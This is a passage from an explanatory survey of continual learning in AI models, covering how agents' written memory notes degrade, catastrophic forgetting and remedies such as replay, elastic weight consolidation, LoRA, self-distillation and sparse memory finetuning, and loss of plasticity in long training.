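Zhang and colleagues studied why distilled notes become less useful. They took 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without notes, then had it update a set of lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions in view. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved them all, so repeated rewriting caused the decline, not the experience itself. The model sometimes grouped unrelated puzzles together or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.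 In the database example, that would mean shortening "electronics prices are in cents" to "prices are in cents".

Newer models had the same problem when they fully controlled their own notes. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below its starting level. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping raw episodes as evidence and rewriting them less often, but they don't think raw episodes can be the long-term answer because the history grows without limit.

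### How old and new records compete

Adding a record to external memory doesn't erase the earlier ones. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) tested whether this prevents forgetting by giving an agent 200 examples of one task and then 200 of another, with a single store for both. They expected three problems: the search could return irrelevant records (retrieval pollution), other records could displace useful ones from the context window (context competition), and a larger store could make the right record harder to find (memory dilution).

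In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the agent first learned to put an object somewhere and then to put a *clean* object somewhere. When its memory stored raw transcripts, experience of the first task lowered its score on the second from 80.5% to 71.0%. The old transcripts showed a procedure that looked right but skipped the cleaning. The drop came from cases the agent could not solve without memory, where it presumably relied most on what it retrieved. When its memory stored short written insights instead, experience of the first task raised its score on the second from 65.5% to 72.0%.

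Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that abstract insights are safer to reuse. But the final scores, 71.0% and 72.0%, are almost the same, and transcripts were far better when the agent did only one kind of task. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports similar results for coding agents, which sometimes copied exact commands from an old transcript into a project where they caused errors. This may explain why full histories did well on Continual Learning Bench, where each series stays in one environment and details usually remain relevant.

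The clearest case of forgetting came from BabyAI, a simple grid world. When the software stored each insight as a separate entry, experience of the first task raised the score on the second from 32% to 47%. This was the largest benefit in the study, but the score was still below the 49% the agent achieved with no memory. The agent then did 10 points worse on the first task, because near-identical notes from the second displaced the older ones in the search results. The evidence is limited to one pair of tasks in each environment and two runs per condition.

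Better search would solve only part of this problem. *REM* (2026) argues that the value of a record depends on the agent's state when it receives the record. For example, a note about a bug's likely location helps the agent before it finds the bug and distracts it afterwards. REM therefore determines when to recall a record while the task is under way. RIZZ keeps separate playbooks for different families of tasks, and treats a rule as general only after the rule has worked in several families.

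### What a notebook can teach

Notes can supply information, and for practical purposes they can also supply a new capability, though only by combining abilities the reader already has. For example, a person with amnesia who forms no new memories could use a notebook to look up where they live and what their doctor said. If they could subtract and multiply but had never learned long division, they could also follow written steps in the notebook to correctly solve division problems they had never seen.

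Now suppose they move to a country whose language has two vowels that sound identical to them. The notebook can list which words contain which vowel and describe where to put the tongue, but reading it won't enable them to hear the difference. That usually takes long practice with correction.

People with amnesia can often still learn through practice. Henry Molaison, who had amnesia, got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember the earlier sessions. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division in human memory, between declarative memory for facts and events and non-declarative memory for skills and habits. An agent with fixed weights and a store of notes is roughly the opposite of Molaison, because it has a record of every session but practice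 does not change the model.

Changing M(x) selects from the set of behaviours that π_θ can produce when some text precedes the task, whereas training changes the set itself. The set can be very wide, because a note can contain a program for the agent to run, or examples of something that nobody can put into words. In *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), a fixed model learns to recognise new categories from a growing store of labelled examples, with no description of what defines each category. So examples may still teach a skill that is hard to describe in writing. But the model could use the examples only because earlier training had taught it to classify in this way.

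Experiments don't yet show the limit of what a model can do with text memory. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the ALFWorld agent succeeded on 54% of the harder task without memory and 80.5% with transcripts of the same task. Memory therefore let it solve more than half of the cases it had failed, though it might have solved some of those on another try anyway. A stricter test would use problems that a model never solves in many attempts without notes. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse, taking 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least once in ten attempts. After one round of note-taking, it failed a third of them in all ten attempts. Poor notes can evidently keep a model from using a capability that its weights still support.

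### The case for learning in text

Letta, a company that grew out of an early memory system called MemGPT, argues that agents should learn "in token space", by updating the text they keep. Its main reason is that the text stays usable when the developer replaces the model.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that most of what an employee learns on the job is specific to the employer and can be kept in notes and documentation. General intelligence can improve with each new model, which is given the notes and condenses them. In the essay's example, a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task, leaving 500,000 for memories. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens each would fill that space in 50 days, while a total of 1,000 tokens a day would fill it in 500. More detailed documentation would stay on disk until the agent needed it.

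That estimate assumes the model can use half a million tokens of notes without confusion. Evidence on interference in long contexts gives reason to doubt this. Keeping the notes on disk brings back the problem of finding them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which moving capability from weights to stored text makes changes easier to make and interpret, but makes recall less stable. Out-of-date and low-quality entries also build up, so there must be some way to remove them.

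Notes may also be less portable than Letta's argument requires. *Learning on the Job* (2026) discusses MemCollab, an earlier system whose developers found that giving one model's memory to another could make the second score lower than it did with no memory. The notes had captured the first model's habits along with knowledge of the task. A new model might be able to rewrite the notes it inherits, but the results on repeated rewriting suggest that this is risky too.

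The essay proposes training models to handle irrelevant notes. A model would finish a task and write notes, then a fresh copy would attempt a mix of similar and unrelated tasks with those notes in its context. The reward would depend on how well both the model and the copy did, minus a penalty for length. This should teach models what to write down and when to ignore it, but the author hasn't tried it.

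Dorovatas and colleagues doubt that text alone will be enough, because a model with fixed weights can't adapt to fundamental changes in its environment, and a store of text either grows without limit or loses important details when compressed. They propose that agents learn quickly through stored records and periodically train the most useful lessons into the model's weights. Their paper describes a design but reports no experiments. The design depends on updating the weights repeatedly without erasing what the model already knows.

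## Writing new knowledge into weights without erasing old knowledge

An agent that periodically trains lessons into its weights, as Dorovatas and colleagues propose, benefits only if each round of training preserves earlier lessons. Gradient descent does nothing to ensure this. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described the loss of earlier learning during new training as catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting. In a language model, the loss can extend to general abilities such as arithmetic, and to safety training.

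Preventing it involves a trade-off between stability, which is keeping old knowledge, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn from further training. A model that never updates is perfectly stable and learns nothing. Large, unrestricted updates teach it quickly and overwrite more. (Plasticity can also decline after long training, whether or not the model has forgotten anything, which is a separate problem.)

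To measure forgetting, researchers train a model on K tasks in order and test it on every task after each stage. Write R(i,k) for its accuracy on task k after training on task i. Backward transfer is the average change in the earlier tasks between the moment the model learned them and the end of the sequence:

BWT = 1/(K−1) × Σ [R(K,k) − R(k,k)], for k = 1 to K−1

Suppose a model scores 80% on the first of three tasks and 70% on the second, each measured just after learning that task. After learning the third task, it scores 50% on the first and 66% on the second. Backward transfer is the average change, (−30 − 4)/2, or −17 percentage points. A negative value means forgetting. The value can be positive if learning later tasks improves performance on earlier ones, as *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) reported on a set of image-recognition tasks.

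A model that learns nothing has a backward transfer of zero, so backward transfer means little without the scores on the new tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also reports forward transfer, the average of R(k−1,k) − R(0,k), which compares a model's score on a task it hasn't trained on yet with the original model's score on that task. A positive value indicates that the model learned something more general from earlier training.

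### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a model computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input (1,1) should give 2, and the model has learned this with weights (1,1). In task B, the input (1,0) should give 3. If the model trains only on B, its loss is ½(w₁ − 3)², and the gradient is (w₁ − 3, 0). Training therefore raises w₁ from 1 to 3 and never changes w₂. The final weights, (3,1), are right for B, but they give 4 instead of 2 for A.

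The weights (3,−1) would have fitted both tasks, so the model had enough capacity. Training would have had to lower w₂ to reach them, but B's gradient contained no information about A that could have caused this.

Replay supplies the missing information by mixing old examples with the new ones. The loss becomes ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + ½(w₁ − 3)², which is zero only at (3,−1), so gradient descent finds those weights. As w₁ rises, the growing error on A pushes w₂ down. Chen and colleagues call replay the most direct remedy for forgetting, but the developer must store old data, which may be private. The amount of data to replay also grows as the model is trained on more.

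Another option is to give each task its own weights, say (1,1) for A and (3,1) for B. Training on one task then cannot damage performance on the other. However, the system has to recognise which task it is facing, and what it learns from one task helps it less with another.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to protect old tasks without replaying their data. Their method, which they introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), is called elastic weight consolidation, after a process in the brain that makes synapses less changeable when they matter for old tasks. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) writes it as

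L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i measures how important the weight was, using the average squared gradient, on the old data, of the log-probability the model assigns to its outputs. F_i is large when a small change in the weight would noticeably change the old answers, so the penalty keeps that weight closer to w_i*.

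In the example, both weights matter equally to A, so each F_i is 1. With λ = 1 the total loss is

½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

Its minimum is at (2,1), where the model outputs 3 for A and 2 for B, so it is wrong by 1 on both. Changing λ only shifts error between A and B. A is wrong by 2/(1+λ) and B by 2λ/(1+λ), which always add up to 2.

The penalty fails here because it treats the weights separately, while A depends only on their sum. The F_i are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, whose other entries describe how weights matter in combination. For task A, all four entries are 1, and the penalty from the full matrix is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². w₁ can now rise without penalty if w₂ falls by the same amount, so training on B reaches (3,−1) without any data from A. This penalty equals A's loss here because the model is linear. In a real network, even the full-matrix penalty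 only approximates the old loss, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move further from their old values.

The full matrix is also far too big to use. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 4 billion weights would need 16 billion billion entries, or about 32 million terabytes at two bytes each. Developers normally use the diagonal because it needs only one number per weight. Researchers have looked for options in between. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025), for instance, argues that in diffusion models that generate images, a rank-one matrix is a good approximation of the full one and takes almost no extra computation.

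### Twenty facts, one after another

The two-weight example shows why a model can forget. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model does forget under current methods, using a deliberately simple task. They wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next, so every update acted on a model that the previous ones had changed.

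One fact was that a metal called zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. A model can memorise that sentence without being able to use it, so the researchers used five kinds of question to test whether the model could recall each fact, paraphrase it, apply it, combine it with other knowledge, and contrast it with what is normally true. For example, they asked whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside.

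Strict grading required the model to correctly conclude that the vessel would melt, while lenient grading required it only to state the relevant fact. If a model scores much higher under lenient grading, it can recite facts that it can't use. Strict accuracy is a reasonable test of whether a model has learned a fact, because a person who could repeat the sentence about zorvathine but thought the vessel would be safe would not have understood it.

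The researchers compared training on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a particular situation, and contrasts with common knowledge. After training on a single fact, lenient accuracy exceeded strict accuracy by 26 to 28 points with the repeated statement, but by only 3 to 4 points with the varied examples. The pattern was the same in the larger Qwen3-8B and with full fine-tuning.

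Training on the repeated statement for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve performance on the harder questions. Varied examples helped even when they only recalled and restated the fact in different ways, without worked applications. This fits Lampinen's finding that models generalise better after training on rephrasings and consequences of a fact.

The difference was much greater after all twenty facts. The researchers also tried self-distillation, with the fact in the teacher's prompt only.

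| How the model learned each fact | Strict accuracy on facts 1–19 at the end |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers (off-policy) | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's answers (on-policy), minimising D(teacher‖student) | 27% |
| Distillation on the student's answers (on-policy), minimising D(student‖teacher) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

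A second set of invented facts gave 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples.

Even with the best method, the model answered only 46% of the questions correctly. The original model scored 91% with the fact in its prompt, but its answers were graded more leniently, so the two scores aren't comparable. A later test allows a fairer comparison. After the model had learned all twenty facts from varied examples, the researchers put each fact back into the prompt and asked the questions about applying and combining it. Strict accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 45.6% on the same kinds of question when the model had to rely on its weights.

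The researchers then tested whether a fact's survival depends on how the model learned it or on the training that follows. They trained the model on one fact and then on the same ten others, using either repeated statements or varied examples for each stage. When the ten later facts used repeated statements, strict accuracy on the first fact was 9.0% if the model had learned it by repetition and 7.8% if it had learned it from varied examples. When the later facts used varied examples, accuracy was 47.8% and 44.2%, respectively. Changing the later training made an average difference of 37.6 points, while changing how the model learned the first fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore can't ensure that a fact survives later updates just by teaching it well.

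Some of the forgotten facts had also left traces. The researchers tracked the log-probability the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact, but a median of 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained. Because the scale is logarithmic, losing the rest of the rise can still make a statement much less probable. If learning a fact raised the log-probability from −40 to −10, keeping 69% of the rise would leave it at −19.3. The statement would be about 11,000 times less probable than just after training, but still far more probable than at the start.

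In those 54 cases, 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. Training on one repeated sentence seems to teach a model to produce that sentence whatever the question, which hides older facts as well as damaging them. O'Neill and colleagues say they haven't shown that the hidden facts can be recovered.

Separating the adapters did not help much either. The researchers added a penalty to make each new adapter act on different directions in the model's internal vectors than the earlier adapters did. The overlap fell by more than half, but strict accuracy rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

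The study has two important limits. Most of the facts contradicted what the model already knew, which may make them harder to learn than ordinary new facts. The study also did not control the size of the updates, and repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, so some of the benefit of variety may come from smaller weight changes. The updates also badly damaged the model's general performance. After twenty facts with varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

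### Why on-policy training forgets less

In the distillation experiments, the model retained at least twice as much when it trained on its own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on whether an attempt succeeded, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

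The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. In the small network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

On-policy training keeps this divergence small because it strengthens answers that the model already gives. Suppose the original model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.6, correctly with probability 0.3, and correctly in different words with probability 0.1. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong reply and scales up the correct ones in proportion, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence D(new‖old) is 0.92. If supervised fine-tuning instead uses only examples with the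 second wording, the probability of that wording moves towards 1 and the divergence approaches 2.30, even though the model is no more accurate than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where attempts either succeed or fail, the policy-gradient method behind this kind of reinforcement learning converges on the successful policy closest to the starting one. They also tested the explanation on the digit task by working out which correct labels would move the network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage evidently comes from the answers the model learns to give rather than the algorithm used to train it.

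Lai and colleagues independently found that reinforcement learning forgets less, and attributed this to learning from failed attempts. To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version that trained only on the model's own correct answers. It forgot roughly as little as ordinary reinforcement learning. An off-policy method that used wrong answers forgot roughly as much as supervised fine-tuning.

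The two-weight example supports part of this. The weights (3,−1) are further from the starting point than (3,1), yet only (3,−1) preserves task A, so distance in the weights is a poor guide to forgetting. But divergence on the new task can't be the whole explanation. Both sets of weights give exactly the same answer to B, so no measurement on B could distinguish them, although (3,1) has forgotten A. The relationship probably describes the solutions that training tends to find, and it might not hold with a different method. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

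### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and often a developer has only examples of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model in two roles:

1. The student sees a question x and writes an answer.
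2. The teacher, which also has an expert's demonstration c in its context, goes through the student's answer and computes its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In the notation used for policies, the loss is D(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x,c)). In practice, the researchers got better results with the divergence reversed, and they used a running average of the student's weights for the teacher. The method depends on in-context learning because the teacher's only advantage over the student is that it can use the demonstration.

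On a tool-use benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when given a demonstration. Its behaviour with the demonstration also stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 after supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The student can therefore learn from solutions written in roughly its own style.

The researchers taught one model three skills in sequence: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With SDFT, the model learned each new skill while keeping the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once it began learning the next. They also taught a model about natural disasters from 2025, which were too recent to be in its original training data. It answered 89% of direct questions completely correctly after SDFT and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect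 questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. The original model, given the right article in its context, scored 91% on direct questions and 100% on indirect ones, so SDFT had put most of the articles' information into the weights.

O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite: supervised fine-tuning on varied examples did much better than on-policy distillation. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. O'Neill's model was smaller, and it learned its facts one at a time over twenty updates instead of from a collection of articles. Its teacher was the current version of the model, including any damage from earlier updates. Model size probably matters, because SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at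 14 billion. Smaller models are worse at learning from a demonstration, so they make worse teachers.

SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and takes about four times as long, because the student writes answers during training. The student may also copy the teacher's habits, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text..." when it has no text. The researchers had difficulty using SDFT to make large changes, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it had not done so before, and some forgetting remained. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's answer as the complete target at every step, which favours plasticity over stability.

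### Changing only part of the model

The remaining approach is to limit which weights can change, or how. LoRA, originally designed to save memory, restricts each update to a low-rank addition. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, while the best LoRA model solved 22.4%. But the LoRA model did better on unrelated questions about science and common sense, scoring 61.7% against 54.5%.

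LoRA generally learned more and forgot more at higher ranks, where the rank is the width of the thin matrices. When trained on programming questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on new problems and forgot less. In mathematics, LoRA at the same rank forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, which seemed to offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting overall.

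*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new data equally well, so its advantage isn't simply a result of learning less. But with a high learning rate, LoRA can forget more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) combined LoRA with a diagonal penalty much like the one in elastic weight consolidation, which reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but also made the model learn more slowly or learn less.

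A low-rank update is still applied to every token that passes through the layer, so it can affect answers on any subject. Sparse memory fine-tuning confines the change to a small part of the model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a memory layer in place of one feed-forward network. The layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, it finds the slots whose keys best match the current vector and mixes their values, much as attention does with earlier tokens. Unlike in attention, the keys and values are trained weights, so they persist.

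Updating every slot that the new text uses would still cause forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. The score for slot i is

[c(i) / Σ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is how often the new text uses the slot, the sum covers all the slots, and n(i) is how many of N batches of ordinary text use it. With 1,000 such batches, a slot that 900 of them use gets a second factor of about 0.1, while a slot that three use gets about 5.5. If the new text uses both equally, the rarer slot scores about 50 times higher. Training then changes only the values in the highest-scoring slots.

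Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 facts in sequence, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions on other subjects. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, but by only 11% after sparse updates, which changed 500 slots at a time. The sparse updates taught the model the new facts at least as well as the other two methods did. The model forgot more when the researchers chose the same number of slots based only on how often the new text used them.

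The percentages describe falls from a low starting point, since models that training had barely changed scored about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions. In the main comparison, each method used the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that suited it best. When full fine-tuning and LoRA used the same simple optimiser as the sparse method, they forgot less but learned fewer facts.

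Most language models have no memory layers, which is a larger limit. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B by replacing three of its feed-forward networks. This damaged the model, so they had to retrain the new layers on general conversations before teaching it new facts. Sparse updates then taught it those facts with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught it less and made it worse at mathematics. But this model has only half a billion weights, and both studies tested only factual knowledge, which a system can also look up in a document. Lin and colleagues hope the method will eventually help agents improve at skills such as coding, where looking things up is less useful, but they have not tested this.

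### What stands in the way in practice

In most of these experiments, researchers had a clean set of examples and knew what they wanted the model to learn. A deployed assistant usually has much less to work with. A user might correct it once, in one sentence, as with the programmer whose repository needs an unusual test command. Training repeatedly on a single sentence did worst in O'Neill's experiments, so the system would first have to generate varied examples of the correction. If it misunderstood the correction, all of the examples would contain the mistake.

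The feedback may also be wrong, because users make mistakes, change their minds and sometimes accept bad answers. SDFT relies on expert demonstrations, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from flawed demonstrations or ordinary conversations to future work. Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations, but *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods and found that reinforcement learning was sensitive to noisy rewards.

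Many remedies for forgetting need the original training data, which people who adapt someone else's model often don't have. Replay uses the data directly, and elastic weight consolidation uses it to estimate which weights matter, though the original developer could in principle do this once and publish the estimates. The usual solution is to substitute public text. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 batches of public web text to find the slots worth protecting, and *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* found that broader substitute data led to less forgetting. Substitute data can't protect something it doesn't contain, such as a rare skill or a private set of examples from safety training.

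Giving every user a model that learns from them alone would be expensive. A full copy of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million users would need 14,000 terabytes. Biderman and colleagues note that a rank-16 adapter contains less than 1% as many numbers as the large matrices it modifies, so storing only an adapter for each user would bring the total below about 140 terabytes. That is manageable, but the provider would still have to run the training for each user, load the right adapter for each request, and test a million slightly different models. Training one shared model on everyone's feedback avoids most of this expense, but then one person's mistaken correction or private information can affect the answers that everyone else gets.

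## Loss of the ability to learn

After long training, a network can improve less on new material than it once would have from the same amount of training, even if it remembers everything it has learned. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. They can measure it by training a network on a series of equally difficult tasks and checking whether its scores fall. They can also copy the network at intervals, train each copy on the same held-out task, and compare how quickly the copies learn.

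Forgetting is a loss of performance on old tasks, while loss of plasticity is a reduced ability to learn new ones, so a network can have either problem without the other. Examples of each problem alone, both together and neither appear in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026).

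| | Learns the new task | Learns little of the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps old skills | Tiwari and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, with a prompt that evolves during training, stays good at finding evidence for claims and reaches 40.6% at predicting what programs output | Tiwari and colleagues: the same model, with reinforcement learning alone, stays as good at finding evidence but reaches only 20.4% at predicting output |
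| Loses old skills | Springer and colleagues: OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, learns to answer questions about images while its scores on older text benchmarks fall | Dohare and colleagues: a simulated robot learns to walk, then loses the skill and can't regain it |

### Networks that stop learning

Around 2000, psychologists saw small networks lose plasticity. The problem became prominent in August 2024, when Dohare and colleagues published their experiments in Nature.

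In one experiment, researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 images to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder over time, so falling scores would mean the network was learning less well. It classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a simple linear model that started afresh on every task. Changing the learning rate affected when the decline began but did not prevent it.

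In a second experiment, an image classifier started with five classes of object and received five more at a time until it had 100. At every stage it trained on images from all the classes so far, so that forgetting would not affect the comparison. At each stage, the researchers also trained a new network from scratch on the same images. The original network did better than the new ones at first but fell behind after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower.

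The robot in the table has four legs and learned through PPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then got steadily worse. When the friction stayed the same, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, but by 20 million it was failing every attempt. A robot's data changes as its behaviour changes, even if its surroundings stay the same.

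### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues prevented most of this decline with continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing gradients, and their version also keeps replacing a few of the network's units, the simple elements that make up each layer. It estimates how useful a unit is from a running average:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_k|

Here h is the unit's output and the w_k are the weights that carry it to the next layer. If a unit's output stays at 2 and the sizes of its outgoing weights add up to 3, its utility settles at 6. If the output is only 0.01, the utility settles at 0.03. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

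1. It updates the utility and age of every unit.
2. It adds to a running count of replacements due. When the count exceeds one, it picks the unit with the lowest utility among those above a minimum age.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.
4. It sets the unit's utility and age to zero.

Because its outgoing weights are zero, the new unit doesn't affect the network's answers at first. Gradient descent can then increase those weights if the unit's output helps reduce the loss. The minimum age gives the unit time to become useful, since otherwise its utility of zero would make it the next to be replaced. Replacements are rare. In the 100-class experiment, about one unit in a layer of 512 was replaced every 200 updates.

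With this change, the classifier no longer fell behind fresh networks, and the ImageNet network kept its plasticity for 5,000 tasks. The robot also kept learning, although it needed a small amount of L2 regularisation (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero) as well. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough for lasting plasticity, which also requires a continuing source of randomness. One of their own results fits this conclusion poorly, because L2 regularisation adds no randomness, yet by itself it kept the network improving on ImageNet for at least 5,000 tasks.

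### What might cause it

Researchers have proposed several causes of plasticity loss. The best evidence for a cause comes from changing it and seeing whether plasticity changes too, but most such interventions affect several properties of a network at once.

Inactive units are one possible cause of lost plasticity. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If training shifts the weights so that the input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. The gradient for its incoming weights is then also zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. Most of the units in the robot's network became inactive. Resetting little-used units restored plasticity. This intervention is evidence that inactive units contribute to the loss, but a reset also introduces small weights and new variety, which could also explain the recovery.

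Growing weights could make learning slower. Many networks normalise the output of a layer, so doubling all of the layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Each training step is then half as large while the weights are twice as large, so the effective learning rate, meaning the proportional change in the weights, falls to a quarter. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that preventing this decline reduced the loss of plasticity. Raising the rate again later restored many of the good conditions of early training. The success of L2 regularisation also supports this explanation. But in the robot experiment, L2 regularisation alone kept the weights too small for the robot to commit to good behaviour.

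The rank of a network's internal representations, which is the number of independent signals a layer carries, also tends to fall. If two units always produce the same output, the second adds nothing to the rank. In the 100-class experiment, rank fell sharply under ordinary training and stayed high with continual backpropagation. The algorithm changed much else too, so this correlation doesn't show that falling rank causes the loss of plasticity. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) looked for counterexamples and found that higher rank accompanied more plasticity in some problems and less in others. The number of inactive units and the size of the weights were also inconsistently related to plasticity.

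The last candidate is the shape of the loss surface, which describes how the loss changes as the weights change. Suppose the loss depends on two weights, a and b:

L = ½(100a² + 0.01b²)

This surface is sharply curved along a and almost flat along b. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the step size exceeds 0.02. A step size of 0.01 removes the error in a at once, but takes about 6,900 steps to halve the error in b. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that a real network can end up in a similar state. After 50 tasks, its loss surface curved in many directions, but after 300 it was nearly flat in all but a few. L2-ER and several other methods that preserve plasticity kept more directions usable. This makes curvature a plausible common factor, and *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that no earlier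 explanation accounted for the loss in every setting it examined. But these methods all affect curvature by changing the weights, so it is hard to tell whether curvature is the cause or another symptom.

Plasticity loss may have no single cause. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found several independent mechanisms, so a method that stops one can leave others active. Nonlinearity seems to contribute, since *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents theory and experiments in which deep linear networks keep their plasticity. But these networks can only learn linear functions.

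Researchers have not agreed on what causes loss of plasticity, so they usually infer it from worse performance, as *AltNet* (2025) explains. This inference can be wrong because performance can also fall for other reasons. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks and sometimes helped prevent it on easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their estimates of future reward were unstable, not because they gradually lost plasticity.

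### Long pre-training of language models

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered large language models too expensive to study systematically. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) has since studied smaller ones, with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that converts tokens to vectors. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started the cycle again. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and then discarded it.

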